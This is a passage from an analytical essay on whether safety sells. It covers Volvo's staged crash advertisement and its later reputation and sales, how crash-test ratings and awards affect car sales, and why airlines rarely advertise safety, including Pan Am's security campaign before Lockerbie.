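Volvo agreed to withdraw the advertisements and pay Texas $316,250 for its investigation, according to Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990). It apologized in 19 Texas newspapers and two national ones. A Volvo executive said the company had learned of the modifications only about a week before, and that the commercial re-created a real event in Vermont in 1988. Volvo also said the changes were for the safety of the people involved, which might explain why the Volvos were reinforced but not why the rival cars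 were weakened. The agency denied approving the changes but gave up the account, which was by far its largest.

The Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Makes Smash Return* reported that in August 1991 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, fined Volvo and its advertising agency $150,000 each. Volvo paid the two authorities a total of $466,250, about 1% of its annual advertising budget in North America. If the advertisement did Volvo serious harm, it was by reducing people's trust in the company.

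Ivan Preston, a marketing professor, predicted that Volvo would remain "stuck with a reputation for lying" even if it started telling the truth. For its next crash commercial, Volvo had crew members sign statements that they had used no tricks, and had two employees of the Los Angeles Dodgers baseball team check the cars' speed with the radar guns they used on pitches. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety was still unimpressed, because the cars crashed at 30 mph and most government tests used 35.

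Nobody seems to have isolated the scandal's effect on sales. Volvo's worldwide sales fell by 14% in 1991, but the commercial had run on American cable television, and sales also fell in Britain and Sweden. American sales were already in a slump that had several other causes. By 1999 they had passed their 1986 record, and in the 2001 survey Volvo was still the first brand that Americans associated with safety. The damage to its reputation, if large, did not last. Volvo may have recovered partly because the fake demonstration did not show that its ordinary cars were dangerous, as a hidden defect that killed people would have.

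Volvo's safety claims still expose it to lawsuits. In a class action filed in New Jersey in December 2025, owners allege that Volvo marketed cars as safe even though their rear-view camera displays malfunction, according to Truth in Advertising's *Rear-View Displays in Volvo Vehicles*. The case is pending.

### How rivals caught up

By 2011 Volvo's competitors were selling safety too. Libby cited an advertisement for the Mercedes-Benz M-Class that promoted its sensors for checking blind spots and detecting a drowsy driver. He thought Volvo could protect its position only by staying ahead, with features such as City Safety, which stopped the car automatically before a low-speed collision.

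Libby wrote that carmakers were adding these features because private customers had started to want them, which is good evidence that buyers value safety. Volvo's advantage shrank partly because more people were willing to buy cars for their safety, and published crash-test ratings showed them which other cars performed well.

Consumer Reports' 2026 guide says that other brands have caught up, though it still considers Volvo's reputation for safety innovation deserved. In the organization's safety ranking of car brands, Mazda came first, with more than 80% of its models in the top category, and Volvo came 12th, with 25% of its models there, as Zachariah reported in *Mazda overtakes Volvo in new safety testing*.

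Consumer Reports blamed Volvo's fall to 12th on distracting controls, not on worse protection in a crash. Besides crash protection, its ranking considers handling, standard crash-prevention equipment and how much the controls distract the driver. The electric EX30 had the lowest usability score. Volvo still finished ahead of Toyota, Lexus, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, but a buyer who wants the safest car and trusts this ranking now has 11 brands to consider before Volvo.

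### Safety as a "superpower", and the latest sales

In September 2024 Jim Rowan, then Volvo's chief executive, told investors that "safety is our superpower" and that people think about safety much more viscerally after bringing home their first child. Volvo's shares were at their lowest since the company listed on the stock market in 2021. Hogg attributed the fall to weak demand for electric cars, the withdrawal of subsidies and rising tariffs, which have little to do with whether buyers value safety.

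Volvo had just changed its main target from higher revenue to a larger share of the premium market, and it hoped safety would attract customers from other brands. Its new commercial followed a couple expecting a baby and ended with a Volvo braking automatically before it could hit the pregnant woman in the street. The commercial was unusual because it promoted protection for people outside the car.

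The strategy has not yet produced growth. Volvo's American sales fell 32% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, and Carscoops attributed much of the decline to the aging XC60. From September to November 2026, the company's worldwide sales fell 17% to 150,919 cars, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Volvo Cars'ın küresel satışları Çin ve ABD'deki zayıf talebin etkisiyle yüzde 17 geriledi*.

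Volvo blames the fall in sales on local competition and a weak economy in China, and on record-low consumer confidence and the end of incentives for electric and plug-in hybrid cars in the United States. It says that demand for electric cars in Europe is strong, but that production of the new EX60 has increased more slowly than planned and that updates to other models have also held back deliveries. Volvo has reason to blame the market rather than its own brand, but these problems would reduce sales however much buyers valued safety. The figures can't show how many cars Volvo would have sold without its reputation. Even after the fall, it was selling about 600,000 cars a year, well above the record it set in 2014.

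## How crash-test ratings let buyers compare cars on safety

A buyer who trusted Volvo's reputation still couldn't tell whether a particular Volvo would protect a family better than a particular Mercedes. Crash-test ratings made that comparison possible. Like other safety ratings, they are scores or awards published by a body other than the seller. They also give researchers a better test of whether safety sells than Ford's campaign or Volvo's brand do, because the rules for earning an award sometimes change while the cars stay the same.

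### From a crash to a grade

In 1972 Congress asked for information that would let buyers compare how well cars protect people in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, set up the New Car Assessment Program in response and ran the first tests in 1978 on 1979 models. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the process. NHTSA bought cars from ordinary dealers. In the frontal test, a cable pulled the car into a fixed barrier at 35 mph with belted dummies in the front seats. Instruments recorded the forces on each dummy's head and chest, and NHTSA used research on human injuries to estimate the chance of serious injury from these readings.

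At first NHTSA published the injury scores themselves, which meant little to most buyers. After Congress asked for something clearer in 1992, NHTSA switched to stars. On the original frontal scale, five stars meant a 10% or lower chance of serious injury, four stars meant 11% to 20%, and one star meant 46% or more.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, began its own frontal ratings in 1995. It grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, based on damage to the cabin as well as forces on the dummy. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) describes how its side test is scored. A 3,300-pound barrier hits the parked car at 31 mph. If the pillar between the front and back doors ends up at least 12.5 cm from the center line of the driver's seat, the structure is rated good. At 12.4 cm it is only acceptable, which adds two demerits.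 Injuries to the dummies add more. A car with no more than six demerits gets a good grade for the whole test, and one with 8 to 20 gets an acceptable grade. Cars that do well enough across all the tests receive the "Top Safety Pick" award.

Several governments, motor clubs and consumer groups back Euro NCAP, the European program. By 2005 it was also launching dummy heads at car hoods to measure the danger to pedestrians, and giving extra points for seat belt reminders. Its inspectors could lower a score if they saw a hazard that the dummy had happened not to hit. Carmakers complained that these adjustments were subjective and hard to replicate.

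### From fighting the tests to advertising them

American carmakers spent years and millions of dollars attacking NHTSA's program as inaccurate and misleading, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019). Jack Gillis, who wrote it, considers this a mistake, because American cars did better in the tests than Japanese ones until the Japanese companies redesigned their cars and overtook them. Gillis is an advocate who works on *The Car Book*, a buyer's guide based on the tests, and he gives no sources for the spending. But carmakers did change their minds. Gillis quotes Lee Iacocca, who had told President Nixon that safety was killing the car business but later announced "You can teach an old dog new tricks" in full-page advertisements for Chrysler.

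By 2005, carmakers were telling GAO that test results had become an important marketing tool, and many advertised their five-star ratings. Ford had sent its dealers photographs of crashed cars as early as 1956. Automotive Fleet's *Ford Displays Crash-Tested Taurus and Its Crash-Test Dummies* (2008) reported that Ford promoted the car's Top Safety Pick award at that year's New York auto show by displaying a Taurus that had hit a wall at 35 mph.

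Carmakers also changed the cars, though sometimes only in the places the tests measured. In 2012 IIHS added a frontal test in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. The average grade was about "marginal". Carmakers redesigned 97 models, and by 2016 three-quarters of cars earned a "good" grade. IIHS suspected that the passenger's side had not improved as much, and began testing it in 2017. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good), the cars it tested averaged 3.4 on the driver's side and 2.3 on the passenger's.

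### What an award does to sales

Cars that win safety awards may also be better in other ways, so higher sales don't prove that the award attracted the buyers. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, got around this problem by using changes in the IIHS rules. In the years they studied, a Top Safety Pick always needed good grades in four tests, covering a wider frontal crash, a side crash, roof strength and head restraints. The other requirements became stricter every year:

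| Minimum grade for the award | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow frontal crash, driver's side | Acceptable | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Narrow frontal crash, passenger's side | None | None | None | None | Acceptable |
| Headlights | None | None | None | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Crash-prevention technology | None | Basic | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |

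Suppose a car has good grades in the four constant tests and an acceptable grade in the driver's side test. It wins the award as a 2015 model, but an identical 2016 model doesn't. Duong and Scott held each model's grades on all eight tests constant, so the remaining differences in which models won came from changes in the rules. They also controlled for each model's usual popularity and its brand's sales in each city each year. Their data covered about 5.3 million new vehicles registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019.

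The award raised demand for a model by an estimated 11%, so a model that would otherwise have sold 90,000 cars would sell about 99,900. Applying the rules of earlier years to the same cars showed no significant effect, which supports the idea that buyers were responding to the award itself. But the 11% estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 25%, or up to 22,000 extra cars in this example.

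The 11% also includes the effect of promotion, because dealers and carmakers advertise a model more when it wins. It may therefore overstate how much buyers care about safety, but a carmaker deciding whether to pay for a safer design would want to count the effect of promotion, minus the cost of the advertising. Much of the gain also probably comes from buyers who would otherwise have chosen a rival model. Award winners already made up 46% of the vehicles in the data, and if every model won, the award would give none of them an advantage.

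Duong and Scott report effects of similar size for NHTSA's five-star rating. However, the text and table in their appendix are inconsistent about the size of the effect and whether it is statistically significant, so this result adds little.

In an earlier study, *Crash Test Dummies?* (2004), Pruitt and Hoffer looked at IIHS crash tests shown on the NBC program *Dateline* and, by contrast, found no effect on market shares or share prices. They suggested that the way the tests were presented may have been to blame, and that buyers already had a fair idea which cars were safe. Another possible reason is that IIHS did not yet combine its grades into one overall award, so viewers had to remember and compare the results of separate tests.

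Surveys of dealers suggest a much larger effect than 11%, at least briefly. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* says that Volvo dealers sold 41% more S60 sedans in the week after the car did well in the new frontal test than they had the week before. Subaru dealers reported a 14% rise for the Forester. Sales of the Jeep Patriot, which got a poor grade, fell by only 2%, according to *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*. One week of sales is a noisy measure, some buyers may only have bought sooner, and IIHS has an interest in showing that its tests matter. Still, the contrast between the Forester and the Patriot suggests that a good grade attracts more buyers than a bad one drives away, probably because dealers have reason to talk about good results but not bad ones.

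Sheehan-Connor (2022) found in *Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety* that IIHS tests led carmakers to build safer vehicles and consumers to buy more of the highly rated ones. Given this and Duong and Scott's results, ratings probably affect sales, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Buyers follow the award, not the detailed scores

IIHS publishes a grade for each test as well as the overall award, but buyers seem to use only the award. Liu and colleagues analyzed monthly US sales from 2013 to 2017 and found that award winners sold better. Once they had accounted for the award, a model's average grade on the separate tests made no significant difference to its sales.

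Buyers who look only for the award miss a lot of information. Liu and colleagues estimated how well each car's design protects its driver by comparing crash-test measurements with actual deaths. The average award winner had 7.9 driver deaths per million vehicles each quarter, compared with almost 10 for the average car without the award. Their model predicted only 5.5 for the safest winner, but buyers can't distinguish that car from one that barely qualified from the award alone. Some cars also missed the award because of one weak result, even though they were safer overall than some winners.

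Liu and colleagues then simulated what people would have bought if a precise rating had replaced the award. With car prices unchanged, driver deaths fell by 7.4%. When carmakers could change their prices in response, deaths fell by 5.2%, because makers of the less safe cars would cut prices and keep some of their buyers. About 25,000 people die in vehicles in the US each year, so Liu and colleagues calculate that a 7.4% reduction would save 1,850 lives a year. By the same calculation, a 5.2% reduction would save 1,300. Either reduction would take years to achieve in full, as people replaced their old cars.

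The simulation assumes that buyers would respond to small differences in a numerical score as readily as they respond to an award. That may be optimistic, since the same buyers apparently ignored the detailed grades that IIHS already published. Liu and colleagues also simulated a more modest reform that buyers might find easier to use, in which the same proportion of cars received the award but those with the best overall protection were chosen. Driver deaths fell by 3.8% in that simulation.

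They also estimated that, for the median model, recognition as a safe car was worth about $48 million in profit over its first two years on sale, before subtracting fixed costs such as development. For the middle half of models, the figure ranged from $17 million to $128 million. The fixed costs may be large, because carmakers tend to improve safety when they redesign a car. About 14% of newly redesigned models gained an award they had not held the year before, compared with 3% of other models. A carmaker can recover the cost of a redesign more easily on a model that sells well.

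### When nearly every car gets five stars

As cars improve, a fixed scale becomes less useful. In 2004, more than 95% of NHTSA's front and side crash tests resulted in four or five stars. GAO warned that carmakers had little reason to improve further and that buyers could see few differences between cars. NHTSA made its tests stricter in 2011, but Gillis was still complaining about "starflation" in 2019, and Duong and Scott found that the vast majority of ratings were four or five stars. The stars may also mislead buyers. One consumer group told GAO that most people associate stars with hotels, where three are quite acceptable.

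Good ratings could also hide serious weaknesses. By 2005 IIHS had given 27 vehicles a poor grade in its side test, which used a tall barrier shaped like the front of an SUV. NHTSA gave 21 of them four or five stars, which their makers could truthfully advertise. NHTSA's barrier was lower, and its side rating did not count head injuries.

IIHS has kept its award more selective by repeatedly raising the requirements. The share of models that held one fell from 54% for the 2013 model year to 23% for 2014. When IIHS announced its 2015 awards, its president said carmakers had faced a tougher challenge for the third year in a row. In 2025, IIHS put new emphasis on protecting people in the back seat. No minivan won, and only two large pickups did, according to ConsumerAffairs' *IIHS Safety Tests and Awards*. Raising the requirements preserves the differences between cars' ratings, but most buyers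 probably don't know that the rules have changed, so a car can lose its award and some of its sales without becoming less safe.

Dacia, Renault's budget brand, has said that it does not design its cars to earn five stars, the top Euro NCAP score, partly because the extra driver-assistance equipment would raise their prices. Its Sandero received two stars in 2021 and was Europe's best-selling car in 2024. Many of its buyers evidently either cared more about a low price than a better rating or did not know the rating.

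Many car owners don't use crash-test ratings to compare cars. In *Are you able to name what's factored in a car's safety rating?*, Fernandes (2024) reported a YouGov survey of 1,005 American adults in which 82% said that safety ratings were important when buying a car, but 59% were unsure of their own car's NHTSA rating. Some of them may have checked the rating when they bought the car and forgotten it. Even so, the 82% figure reflects what people said, not necessarily how they chose a car.

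### Safety for the buyer and danger for others

Frontal ratings don't account for weight, one of the most important influences on who survives a collision. Driving a car into a fixed barrier is like driving it into an identical car, so the test doesn't show how extra weight protects occupants in a crash with a lighter vehicle. NHTSA's frontal results are therefore comparable only between vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other. Among 2015 models, the 2,600-pound Honda Fit was a Top Safety Pick and the 5,900-pound Ford Expedition EL was not, but the Expedition would probably protect its occupants better if the two collided head-on.

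Their protection would mean more danger for the people in the Fit. Duong and Scott examined two-car crashes in Texas and found that each extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised the risk of a death by 0.034 percentage points, which is 31% of the average risk of 0.11%. An extra 1,000 pounds in a person's own vehicle was associated with a reduction of similar size. Weight therefore moves much of the danger from one vehicle to the other, which is a third-party harm. GAO cites a 2003 study of frontal collisions between cars and light trucks or vans, which found that almost four times as many people died in the cars.

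A buyer who cares only about the people in their own car would be better informed if ratings included weight. The National Academies report *Shopping for Safety* (1996) recommended giving buyers clearer information about the importance of size and weight. Duong and Scott calculated what might happen if weight counted toward the award itself. They estimated that winning cars had a risk of death 0.018 percentage points lower because of their design, a reduction of about a sixth. (The text of their paper gives a reduction ten times as large, which would exceed the whole risk, but their table and later calculations use the smaller number.) An extra 1,000 pounds therefore protects the people inside nearly twice as much as an award-winning design does. If buyers responded to this as they respond to the award, it would raise demand for the heavier car by roughly 20%:

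0.034 ÷ 0.018 × 11% ≈ 21%

Heavier cars on the road would give other buyers more reason to choose heavy cars too. Duong and Scott estimate that buyers would add about 7 pounds for every 100-pound increase in the average vehicle's weight, and that the resulting deaths among other drivers would cost about $213 million a year. These figures are rough. The standard error on the 20% estimate is more than half the estimate, and the yearly cost ranges from $174 million to $363 million depending on how quickly people replace their cars.

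Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded weight from their proposed rating because including it might have encouraged people to buy vehicles that endanger others. IIHS and NHTSA may not have left weight out for this reason, since crashing every car into the same kind of wall is also much cheaper than crashing cars of different sizes into each other.

Leaving weight out of the ratings does not remove the problem, because buyers can see that an SUV is large. Some experts told GAO that the tests might have made large vehicles more dangerous to others, because carmakers had stiffened these heavier vehicles to withstand hitting a wall.

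Ratings can also reward carmakers for protecting people outside the car. To win an IIHS award, a car must now earn an acceptable or good grade for avoiding collisions with pedestrians. Parents who look for the award to protect their own children therefore also get a car that is better at braking for other people's children. This gives carmakers a commercial reason to protect pedestrians, even if no buyer would pay extra for that alone.

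### What ratings achieved and what the law achieved

American roads became much safer while crash-test ratings were being developed, but most of the improvement had other causes. According to the National Academies, deaths per mile traveled fell by nearly 70% between 1966, when Congress authorized federal safety standards, and the mid-1990s. For most of that period, NHTSA's ratings either didn't exist or consisted of injury scores from a single frontal test. The 1966 law doesn't explain all of the decline either, because people were also wearing seat belts more often and driving drunk less.

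*Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), a conference paper, tried to isolate the effect of the crash tests that IIHS began in 1995. Among cars redesigned before 1995, newer designs were no better than older ones at preventing driver deaths in head-on collisions. After 1995, each year's redesigned cars were safer than the last. The analysis adjusted for airbags, seat belt use, vehicle weight and drunk driving. It attributed to the new trend a 10% fall in driver deaths in head-on collisions between 1991 and 2011, a fifth of the total fall. That fifth may include the effects of other improvements that happened to begin around 1995.

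A legal standard sets a minimum for every new car, including those whose buyers never look at a rating, but gives carmakers no reason to exceed it. Ratings give them a reason if enough of their customers notice. In 2005, the legal frontal test for belted occupants was run at 30 mph and NHTSA's rating test at 35 mph. NHTSA then raised the legal test speed to 35 mph for cars built from September 2007, so every carmaker had to meet the legal minimum at the speed already used for ratings.

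Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. IIHS made it a condition of the Top Safety Pick while it was still optional on many cars, which gave carmakers a reason to make it standard. Federal law has required it on all new cars since the 2012 model year, so, like the seat belt, it no longer distinguishes one brand from another.

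## Why airlines rarely advertise safety

Carmakers eventually began advertising their crash-test results, but airlines almost never advertise safety. The usual explanation is that mentioning safety makes people think of crashes, as GM argued about cars in the 1950s. Airlines were acting on this belief by the 1930s, though there is much less evidence that passengers respond this way.

### How a safety advertisement could backfire

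An airline that advertises its planes as safe may make travelers think about crashes when they otherwise wouldn't have. Because their worry is about flying in general, they may take a train or stay at home instead of choosing that airline. The airline could then gain market share while fewer people fly overall.

If a million people fly a route each year, an airline with a 20% share carries 200,000 of them. If safety advertising raised its share to 21% but frightened away 5% of all passengers, the airline would carry 199,500, or 500 fewer than before. If the advertising frightened away only 3%, the airline would carry 203,700 and gain 3,700 passengers, but its rivals would lose 33,700. A safety advertisement can therefore help the airline that runs it but hurt its rivals much more, which gives them a reason to stop it.

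In the 1930s, airlines saw that one company's crashes could scare passengers away from the others. Time's *Transport Airwomen* reported that after five crashes in the American West within two months, United's Pacific Coast traffic temporarily fell by half and fewer people flew nationwide. But a crash reminds people of danger far more strongly than an advertisement does, so these declines may not show how passengers would react to safety advertising.

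### The unwritten rule of the 1930s

In late 1937, American Airlines advertised a "Low-Level Airway" to California with an average altitude of 1,101 feet. Time's *Transport Low Level* reported that United's president, W. A. Patterson, took this as a claim that American's route was safer. He had reason to be sensitive, as a United plane had crashed near a 12,473-foot peak that October. Time explained that airlines kept a "united front" on the dangers of flying because a customer who heard that one airline's route was risky might take a train instead of switching airlines.

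Patterson replied with an advertisement claiming that United flew over fewer miles of mountains, and then asked "what of it?" The two companies' presidents settled the matter over dinner. Time magazine expected American to return to "noncombustible topics like speed, comfort and hostesses". American had probably hoped to take passengers from United, so Patterson was protecting his own company as well as the industry.

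Richard Popp, a historian at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, studied American airline advertising from the 1920s to the 1970s in *Commercial pacification* (2016). Airlines kept adding seats and had to fill them with new flyers when many people were afraid to fly. Their advertisers treated this fear as a marketing problem, and their campaigns drew on two theories, that the fear was feminine and that it was a sign of immaturity. According to Gioino's *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (2026), Popp found that by the 1930s unwritten rules kept mountains, night flying, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of advertisements.

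Other accounts seem to contradict this. *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015) says that airlines often mentioned safety in the 1920s and 1930s, and *Why safety isn't safe*, from the airline marketing blog Fly the Branded Skies, cites advertisements from the 1930s and 1940s that boasted of safety records. All these accounts could be right, because an airline could call flying safe without showing a mountain or suggesting that a rival was dangerous.

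Reassurance also made more sense when most people were already afraid. American air crashes killed 61 people in 1929, about one for every million miles that passengers flew. John Frederick, a marketing professor, wrote in 1942 that fear was the main reason people gave in surveys for not flying, with cost a distant second. An airline had little to lose by mentioning safety to people who were already too afraid to fly. Frederick advised airlines to pool their money to inform the public about aviation, which would have reassured people without setting one airline against another.

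### Airlines that broke the rule

The most notorious exception was Pacific Air Lines, which ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* on April 28, 1967, that was frank about the fear of flying. The comedian Stan Freberg wrote it. Within days, the airline's vice president of marketing and its director of advertising had lost their jobs. Fly the Branded Skies says that Pacific merged with two other airlines for reasons that had little to do with advertising, contrary to a popular story that the advertisement bankrupted the company. The dismissals suggest that managers disapproved of the advertisement, but they don't show how passengers responded to it.

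Other airlines talked about safety when the public already doubted them. USAir advertised its new safety measures after a series of crashes in the 1990s. Kiwi, a discount airline, boasted of its "perfect safety record" after a crash at another discount airline, ValuJet, made people distrust both airlines. A few years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, shut Kiwi down for safety violations. Zygomatica's *Is aviation safety shameful thing*, a review of airline websites, found that most avoided the subject. Many of the airlines that described their safety procedures in detail were in developing countries with poor safety records, though some well-known Western airlines did too.

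An airline loses little by mentioning a danger that its passengers are already worried about. But if most of the airlines that advertise safety are troubled ones, passengers may start to see such advertisements as a sign of trouble, which would give airlines with good records another reason not to mention safety.

Airline spokesmen gave further reasons in Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989). Bill Jackman of the Air Transport Association, the American airlines' trade group, said an airline that talks about safety and then has an accident looks worse than if it had said nothing. Delta worried that disclosing details of its security measures would help people defeat them.

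American Airlines preferred to advertise the skill of its pilots and mechanics and let passengers draw their own conclusions about safety. One competitor thought even this was too bold and said American was "riding for a fall". The publicist for El Al, Israel's national airline, thought boasting about security would be like issuing a challenge. But El Al could demonstrate its security without advertising it, because passengers could see its guards and had to arrive two hours before an international flight instead of the usual one.

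### Pan Am's security campaign

In 1986 fear of terrorism was keeping Americans off international flights, and Pan Am's revenue was falling. That April the airline said it would seek federal approval to charge transatlantic passengers $5 each way for security. Its vice chairman, Martin Shugrue, predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *$5 on Transatlantic Flights* that travelers would not be afraid to fly airlines with strong security programs. In June, Pan Am advertised a program called Alert that would screen passengers, employees, baggage and aircraft with "unrelenting thoroughness", according to the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990).

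On September 5, 1986, the *Wall Street Journal* published a letter in which Shugrue said that Pan Am left behind any luggage checked by a passenger who missed the plane (Detroit Free Press, 1986). The same day, hijackers seized a Pan Am plane in Karachi, Pakistan, and killed about 20 people.

That month, Pan Am's own consultants reported that its security had serious gaps and that someone could get an extra bag onto a plane in Frankfurt. They wrote that only "good fortune" had prevented an act of terrorism. Pan Am's chief executive later told the commission that management had thought the consultants were trying to win a lucrative contract, but that the airline had eventually adopted most of their recommendations in Frankfurt.

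By 1988 Pan Am was doing the opposite of what Shugrue's letter had promised, at least for passengers connecting from other airlines. Headquarters told its security managers in London and Frankfurt that if one of these passengers failed to board and the bag was already on the plane, "we go!!!!!" Pan Am X-rayed connecting passengers' bags instead of searching them or matching them to passengers. It said an FAA official had approved this orally, but the official denied it.

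On December 21, 1988, a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The commission could not say for certain how the bomb got on board. In 1992 a jury found that Pan Am's willful misconduct was a substantial factor in the disaster, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Air Disaster at Lockerbie Scotland on Dec. 21, 1988, In re*.

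In the Karachi case, a jury considered the advertising itself and found willful misconduct in connection with Alert. Judge Sprizzo upheld the finding in *In re Hijacking of Pan American World Airways, Inc. Aircraft at Karachi*, writing that the trial evidence showed Pan Am had made its claims to encourage travel but had done very little to improve security at foreign airports. The jury also found that the misconduct had not caused the hijacking, so an international treaty limited Pan Am's liability to $75,000 per passenger.

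A Pan Am spokesman said the airline had spent far more on security than the $5 charge brought in, according to Holmes Report's *TV Docudrama Reopens Pan Am's Wounds* (1991). That could be true even if the advertisements were misleading, because the airline also had to spend money to comply with tighter FAA rules.

There seem to be no published figures on how many passengers Alert won back. The $5 charge doesn't show how much passengers valued security either, because they could not decline it. One family on the hijacked plane said in court that they had relied on Pan Am's claims, so the campaign may have attracted some customers. Pan Am filed for bankruptcy in January 1991.

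Lockerbie gave airlines a memorable example of a safety promise that made a disaster look worse. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, told Linshi that it convinced airlines to stop bragging about safety. But it can't have started the taboo, which was already about 50 years old, and it didn't stop USAir or Kiwi from advertising safety.

### Whether airlines have a difference to advertise

Airlines may also rarely advertise safety because they have little to claim over their competitors. Every large American passenger airline must meet the same FAA standards, and passengers may assume they are all safe enough and choose on other grounds. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, when United hired the advertising agency Leo Burnett in 1965 to give it a new image, the agency's research found that people considered the airline dependable but lacking in warmth and fun.

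Even a safer airline would struggle to prove that it is safer. Suppose two airlines each make a million flights a year, and one averages a fatal crash every 5 million flights and the other every 10 million. Over ten years, the first would average two fatal crashes and the safer airline would average one. But if crashes happen at random, the safer airline has a 39% chance of having at least as many as the other. IIHS can test a car's safety by crashing it into a barrier, but nobody can run an equivalent test on an airline's maintenance and training.

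American's chief executive, Robert Crandall, said in 1991 that his airline was ready to compete on safety. He thought it odd that airlines could compete on the thickness of their ham sandwiches but not on maintenance. American had sketched a commercial to use if the FAA ever published safety figures for each airline. The FAA did not, and the commercial never ran. Crandall evidently believed that American had a safety advantage but lacked proof of it from an outside body.

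Private rankings now offer a substitute. The website AirlineRatings publishes an annual list of the safest airlines, based on factors such as fleet age, serious incidents and audits. Its 2025 list put Air New Zealand first and Qantas second. These factors are indirect signs of safety, and there seems to be no study of the list's effect on bookings comparable to Duong and Scott's study of car awards.

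Qantas, the Australian airline, owes some of its reputation for safety to the 1988 film *Rain Man*, which made its record famous without Qantas having to boast about it. In the film, a character refuses to fly with any other airline because Qantas has never crashed. Qantas actually had fatal crashes in its early decades, but none with a jet. The film's publicity doesn't show how many tickets the reputation sold.

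More than 200 people died when a Korean Air plane crashed in Guam in 1997. After the airline had another fatal crash in April 1999, Delta stopped selling seats on Korean Air flights. Korean Air brought in a former Delta executive to overhaul its flight operations, and Delta later resumed the partnership. Delta was much better able than passengers to judge whether Korean Air had improved, so Korean Air could win back business by becoming safer, without advertising to passengers.

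### Fear of flying or lack of proof

No major airline today claims to be safer than a rival, probably partly because a difference would be hard to prove. But that can't explain why the taboo began, because in the 1930s crashes were common and routes over different terrain carried visibly different risks.

Airlines also had differences they could have advertised in 1989. Planes at the major American airlines were 13 years old on average, compared with 7.7 at Lufthansa and less than five at Singapore Airlines. A newer fleet isn't necessarily safer, but 72% of Americans in a survey that year named aging aircraft as a safety problem. American airlines had to follow stricter security rules abroad than their foreign competitors, yet Pan Am was unusual in promoting its security. And if airlines thought passengers took safety for granted, they would have had less reason to fill their advertisements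 with pilots and mechanics. The airlines' explanations and behavior are more consistent with a fear of alarming customers than with having nothing to advertise.

Airlines may still be wrong about how customers would respond to safety advertising. *The best match-up of airline advertising endorsement and flight safety message* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tested airline advertisements with five types of endorser, with and without a safety message. The advertisements that emphasized safety communicated better, and those that combined safety with a child did better than most of the others. But the experiment measured reactions to advertisements, not ticket sales, and did not test whether a safety message makes people less willing to fly on any airline.

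Air travel in 1989 is a rough test of that. After Lockerbie and several other accidents, 64% of Americans in the same survey thought flying had become less safe over the past five years. But Holmes Report reported no sign that air travel was becoming less popular. If months of news about disasters didn't keep many people at home, an advertisement mentioning safety probably wouldn't either. The airlines' fear was more reasonable in the 1930s, when a nervous traveler could easily take the train.

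## Whether passengers avoid an airline after a fatal crash

Passengers may avoid an airline after a fatal crash even if few of them stop flying altogether. Most studies have found that the airline's loss is small, brief or both, although a few airlines have suffered badly.

### Counting the missing passengers

Air travel varies with the seasons and the economy, so simply comparing an airline's traffic before and after a crash can be misleading. Researchers therefore predict how many passengers the airline would have carried without the crash, based on its earlier traffic, the time of year and the state of the market. The shortfall is how far the actual number falls below this prediction. If they predict a million passengers in a month and the airline carries 850,000, the shortfall is 15%.

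That figure measures lost demand only if the airline's fares and schedule stay the same, which they rarely do. Fare cuts bring some passengers back, so the figure understates the lost demand. Flight cuts can make it overstate the loss. If the airline in this example also canceled 10% of its flights, up to 100,000 of its 150,000 missing passengers may have had no seat to buy. But if it canceled those flights because too few people were booking them, fear of the airline could explain that loss too. When a regulator shuts an airline down or grounds its aircraft, the passenger numbers don't show what travelers would have chosen.

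Researchers can allow for a recession or a bad season by comparing the airline with its rivals, but the crash may affect the rivals too. The comparison overstates the damage to the airline if its passengers switch to rivals, and understates it if the crash also puts people off flying with those rivals.

### American crashes from 1960 to 1985

Borenstein and Zimmerman's *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988) examines nearly all fatal American airline accidents from 1960 to 1985. Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs after a crash, but an airline can't insure against losing passengers. Some people had therefore argued that the fear of losing customers would keep airlines careful.

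Borenstein and Zimmerman compared traffic after each accident with the traffic they expected. They found little or no effect before the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. The economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts the loss they estimated at about 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, or roughly 1% of a year's. He describes the decline as real but temporary, a firmer conclusion than Borenstein and Zimmerman drew.

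Before 1978 a federal agency controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly each route. Passengers often had few alternatives, which may be why they barely reacted to crashes. Airlines had little freedom to win them back with discounts, so hidden fare cuts probably don't explain the weak reaction in those years. Fare cuts could explain some of the weak reaction after 1978, and Savage warns that studies of traffic may therefore understate lost demand.

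Borenstein and Zimmerman also measured how crashes affected the airlines' share prices. Shareholders lost an average of about $4.5 million per accident, which was statistically significant but small compared with the accident's total cost to society. If a crash killed 100 people and society valued preventing each death at an illustrative $1 million, the deaths alone would cost more than 20 times what shareholders lost.

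### Traffic and fares in later studies

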